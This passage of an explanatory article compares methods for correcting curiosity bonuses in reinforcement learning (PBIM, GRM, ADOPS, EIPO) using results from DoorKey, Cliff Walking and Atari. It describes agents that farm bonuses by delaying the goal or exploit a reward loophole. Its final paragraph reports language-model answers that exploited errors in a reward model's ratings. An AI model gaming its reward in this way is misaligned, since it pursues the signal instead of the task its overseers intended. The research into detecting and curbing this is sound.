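final reward = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

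For example, a three-step game might give a bonus of 1 at each of the first two steps, with γ set to 0.5 to keep the numbers simple. The last step then gives −(4 + 2) = −6. The discounted total is 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 × 6 = 0 from the start of the game and 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2 from the second step. If the agent had chosen a more surprising action at the second step and received 3 instead of 1, the last step would have given −10, and the total from the second step would still have been 3 − 5 = −2.

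The proof generalises this example. At any point in the game, the total of the remaining bonuses and the final deduction depends only on bonuses the agent has already received. The next action can't change that total, so the bonus doesn't affect which action is best. The proof requires the bonus to be *future-agnostic*, the researchers' term for a bonus that doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later. The ICM and RND bonuses are future-agnostic, but empowerment, which rewards an agent for how much influence its future actions could have, generally isn't.

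Even though the deduction always cancels the bonus, the bonus helps because the agent takes a long time to learn about a deduction at the very end of the game. Until it does, the bonus guides it to new places. PBIM therefore relies on the agent's value estimates being wrong for a while, since an agent with perfect estimates would ignore the bonus from the start.

The large final deduction can also teach the agent to avoid late parts of the game, which works against exploration. The researchers therefore added a normalised version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so the deductions average about zero. The resulting negative bonuses give the agent no reason to end a dull game early, because the final step cancels them.

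The extended paper *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more general method called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). GRM can take each bonus back at any later step, or spread the deduction over several steps, as long as it deducts the whole bonus exactly once and never before the agent has received it. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies. In the experiments, GRM took each bonus back after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the game if that came first. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 1.11 ten steps later. With D = 0, the deduction cancels the bonus immediately, and with a very long delay, GRM becomes PBIM.

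### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

The group tested both methods in MiniGrid DoorKey, a small maze in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward. Instead of using ICM or RND, the group gave the agent a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a position in the current episode, counting visits with and without the key separately.

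This bonus can make an agent put off reaching the goal. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. If it is on its first visit to that square, staying there earns 0.0125 the first time, about 0.008 the second and about 0.006 the third, so it gains by waiting three times before it finishes.

| Training reward | Steps of training to converge | Average steps to reach the goal |
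|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Did not converge | – |
| Goal plus ordinary bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Did not converge | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, delay of 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, delay of 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

The agent needed the bonus to learn the task, but with the ordinary bonus it took far more steps than necessary to reach the goal. GRM removed most of the extra steps, and with a delay of 10 the agent also learned about five times as fast. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because the researchers measured the spread across 16 parallel copies of the maze, not across repeated training runs.

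The results also depended on the settings. When α was 0.02 instead of 0.025, GRM with a delay of 1 and no normalisation never converged. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learned the task without any bonus and took 35.9 steps. Adding the ordinary bonus halved the training time and lengthened the route only to 37.3 steps.

Cliff Walking tested whether a useless bonus would do harm. The agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and the best route takes 13 steps. Without a bonus, the agent learned this route in about 500 episodes. An agent with an ordinary RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards. In final tests, the agent without a bonus and both versions of GRM with a delay of 1 consistently took the best route. GRM with a delay of 10 and no normalisation was noticeably worse, although it had done very well in DoorKey.

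In this test, the researchers made RND's predictor learn very slowly so that the bonus would hardly fade. A faster predictor might have reduced the bonus to almost nothing, leaving no distraction to correct. They also tried a grid 50 squares long, where they expected agents to need the bonus, but an agent without it did about as well as the best corrected methods. Cliff Walking therefore shows that the corrections can limit harm, but not that they keep the benefits of curiosity.

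### Long games and an enormous penalty

A year later, most of the same group tried these methods in Montezuma's Revenge. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PBIM never earned a point there. PBIM divides the total bonus by γᴺ⁻¹ before subtracting it, where γ is the discount factor and N is the number of steps in the episode. With a γ of 0.99 and a limit of 4,500 steps per game, this can multiply the penalty by more than 10¹⁹. In DoorKey, where an episode lasts at most 640 steps, the factor is at most about 620, or about 25 if γ is 0.995.

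The researchers found penalties of the predicted size in their training runs. These penalties quickly drove the agent to choose standing still with near certainty. The researchers ran each version of PBIM only once, but more runs would probably not change the conclusion because the arithmetic explains the failure well.

GRM avoids the largest penalties by subtracting the bonus sooner. In this game it worked best with a delay of 1, but still scored significantly lower than ordinary RND. A delay that short leaves the bonus little time to influence the agent.

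They also tested Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues introduced in 2022. PIES gradually reduces the weight of the bonus to zero. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Its final score was lower than RND's, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

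Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter the agent's choice. The earlier methods make the total bonus independent of the agent's actions, but ADOPS lets some actions earn more bonus than others, as long as the difference doesn't make an action that is bad for the score look good, or a good one look bad.

Suppose the agent expects a score return of 2 and a bonus return of 1 from its current policy, or 3 in total. Jumping over a skull would reduce the score return to 1.5 but raise the bonus return to 1.8. The total would be 3.3, so an ordinary RND agent would jump. ADOPS reduces the bonus for the jump by slightly more than 0.3, which makes jumping slightly worse than the current policy. If the jump had raised the bonus return only to 1.4, the total would have been 2.9, and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus. If an action is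 at least as good for the score but loses so much bonus that its total falls below the current policy's, ADOPS raises its bonus to make up the difference.

ADOPS doesn't require episodes or the future-agnostic condition. But the proof assumes exact values for the score and bonus returns, and a learning algorithm that settles on a policy only if no change to a single action would improve it. In practice, ADOPS uses the agent's estimates of both returns, which are poor early in training. An agent that knows of a few points nearby may wrongly estimate that a trip to an unexplored room would lower its score. ADOPS would then cut the bonus for the trip, although the trip might have corrected the estimate.

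Forbes and colleagues partly dealt with this by introducing the correction gradually, in a version they called ADOPES. In Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS and ADOPES both scored significantly higher than PIES and GRM, with 10 runs for each version of GRM and 20 for each of the other three methods. ADOPES also beat ordinary RND (p = 0.038). This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the researchers compared several versions with RND in a game where results vary widely between runs. Simply changing the bonus weight might also bring some of the improvement. ADOPES learned faster when the researchers halved the initial weight, and they concluded that PIES had probably done well early on because RND's usual weight was too high.

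### Adjusting the weight automatically

Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) keeps the bonus unchanged and adjusts the weight given to the score. It is designed to maximise score plus bonus while requiring the agent to earn as much score as the best score-only policy would. That amount isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a score-only policy alongside the main one.

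1. The *mixed policy* learns from score plus bonus, and the *score policy* learns from the score alone. They share the layers that process the screen.
2. In one stage, the mixed policy plays and the score policy learns from its games.
3. When progress stops, they swap roles. The score policy plays and the mixed policy learns.
4. After that stage, the algorithm estimates which policy earns more score. If the mixed policy earns less, the algorithm gives the score more weight. If it earns more, the score loses weight.

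In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the score policy earns almost no points at first, so the mixed policy can easily match its score while following the bonus. Once points become available, the algorithm can prioritize them over the bonus.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small map like the one they used to explain the problem. The agent earned +1 for each step at a spot near the top, while dots along the bottom corridor moved to new random positions in every episode and kept producing an RND bonus. The dots distracted the ordinary RND agent, which earned less reward than an agent without a bonus. The EIPO agent earned more than either. EIPO lowered the weight of the task reward for about the first half million steps, then raised it after the agent had found the rewarding spot.

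They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated how likely one method was to beat another in a typical game. RND had a 49% chance of beating PPO trained on the score alone. EIPO had a 65% chance of beating PPO and a 59% chance of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games EIPO gave the score more weight as training went on, but in some it did the opposite. In Carnival, a late shift towards exploration coincided with a jump in the score, which a fixed decay schedule would have made less likely.

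EIPO's gain in easy games didn't seem to hurt its performance in hard ones. In games where RND beat score-only training, EIPO averaged 436 times PPO's score, compared with 385 for ordinary RND and 384 for the shrinking bonus. These averages are probably this large because PPO scored almost nothing in a few games, and EIPO's confidence interval ran from 109 to 875, so the three methods are indistinguishable here. Another method, which kept the two policies similar without requiring the mixed one to match the best score, averaged only 1.5 times PPO's score.

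The shrinking bonus did much better here than PIES did in Montezuma's Revenge. This may be because PIES removed the bonus completely halfway through training, while Chen and colleagues reduced theirs to a preset minimum.

"Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization", which introduced EIPO, also searched for the best fixed bonus weight in a smaller set of games and found none that worked well in all of them. In James Bond, where the paper's standard RND agent had done badly, a bonus about as large as the score reward helped a great deal. The same balance made results worse in Yars' Revenge. EIPO outperformed RND even when RND used a weight chosen separately for each game.

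This makes EIPO the best-supported choice for someone who has a new game and doesn't know whether it needs curiosity. In MIT CSAIL's *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity*, Zhang-Wei Hong, one of the lead authors, said that a problem that once took a week could now take a few hours. He was referring to time saved on tuning, but EIPO still has settings of its own. Its gains were less consistent in preliminary tests with ICM in place of RND. EIPO also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the best, because it compares the mixed policy with the best score policy it has found so far, which may be far from the best possible. ADOPS does have a proof, but Forbes and colleagues compared it with RND in only one Atari game and didn't include EIPO.

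### What a guarantee leaves open

Preserving the best policy doesn't ensure that an agent will learn it. A bonus of zero preserves the best policy but doesn't help the agent find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. PBIM was also proved to preserve the best policy, but its agent stood still in that game.

These methods also do not rule out every strange behaviour. Once an RND agent has collected all the points it can get, jumping over a skull does not lower its score, so ADOPS does not need to reduce the bonus for jumping. Forbes and colleagues mention this habit as a reason to correct the bonus, but they report scores, not how often their agents went near skulls.

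When curiosity is the only reward, EIPO and PBIM have no best policy to preserve. The curious Pong agent received no reward for points, so every policy was equally good by extrinsic reward. Any policy would satisfy EIPO's requirement, and PBIM would cancel the only reward the agent had.

If the score has a loophole, a method that preserves the best policy for the score also preserves the loophole. An agent in the cursed treasure room of Montezuma's Revenge would still do best by collecting gems forever. Prediction error may help with faulty rewards if it counts as a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used it this way to choose among a language model's 512 answers to each problem in a set of school maths problems. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward model's ratings raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, because the highest-rated answers had often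 exploited errors in the ratings.
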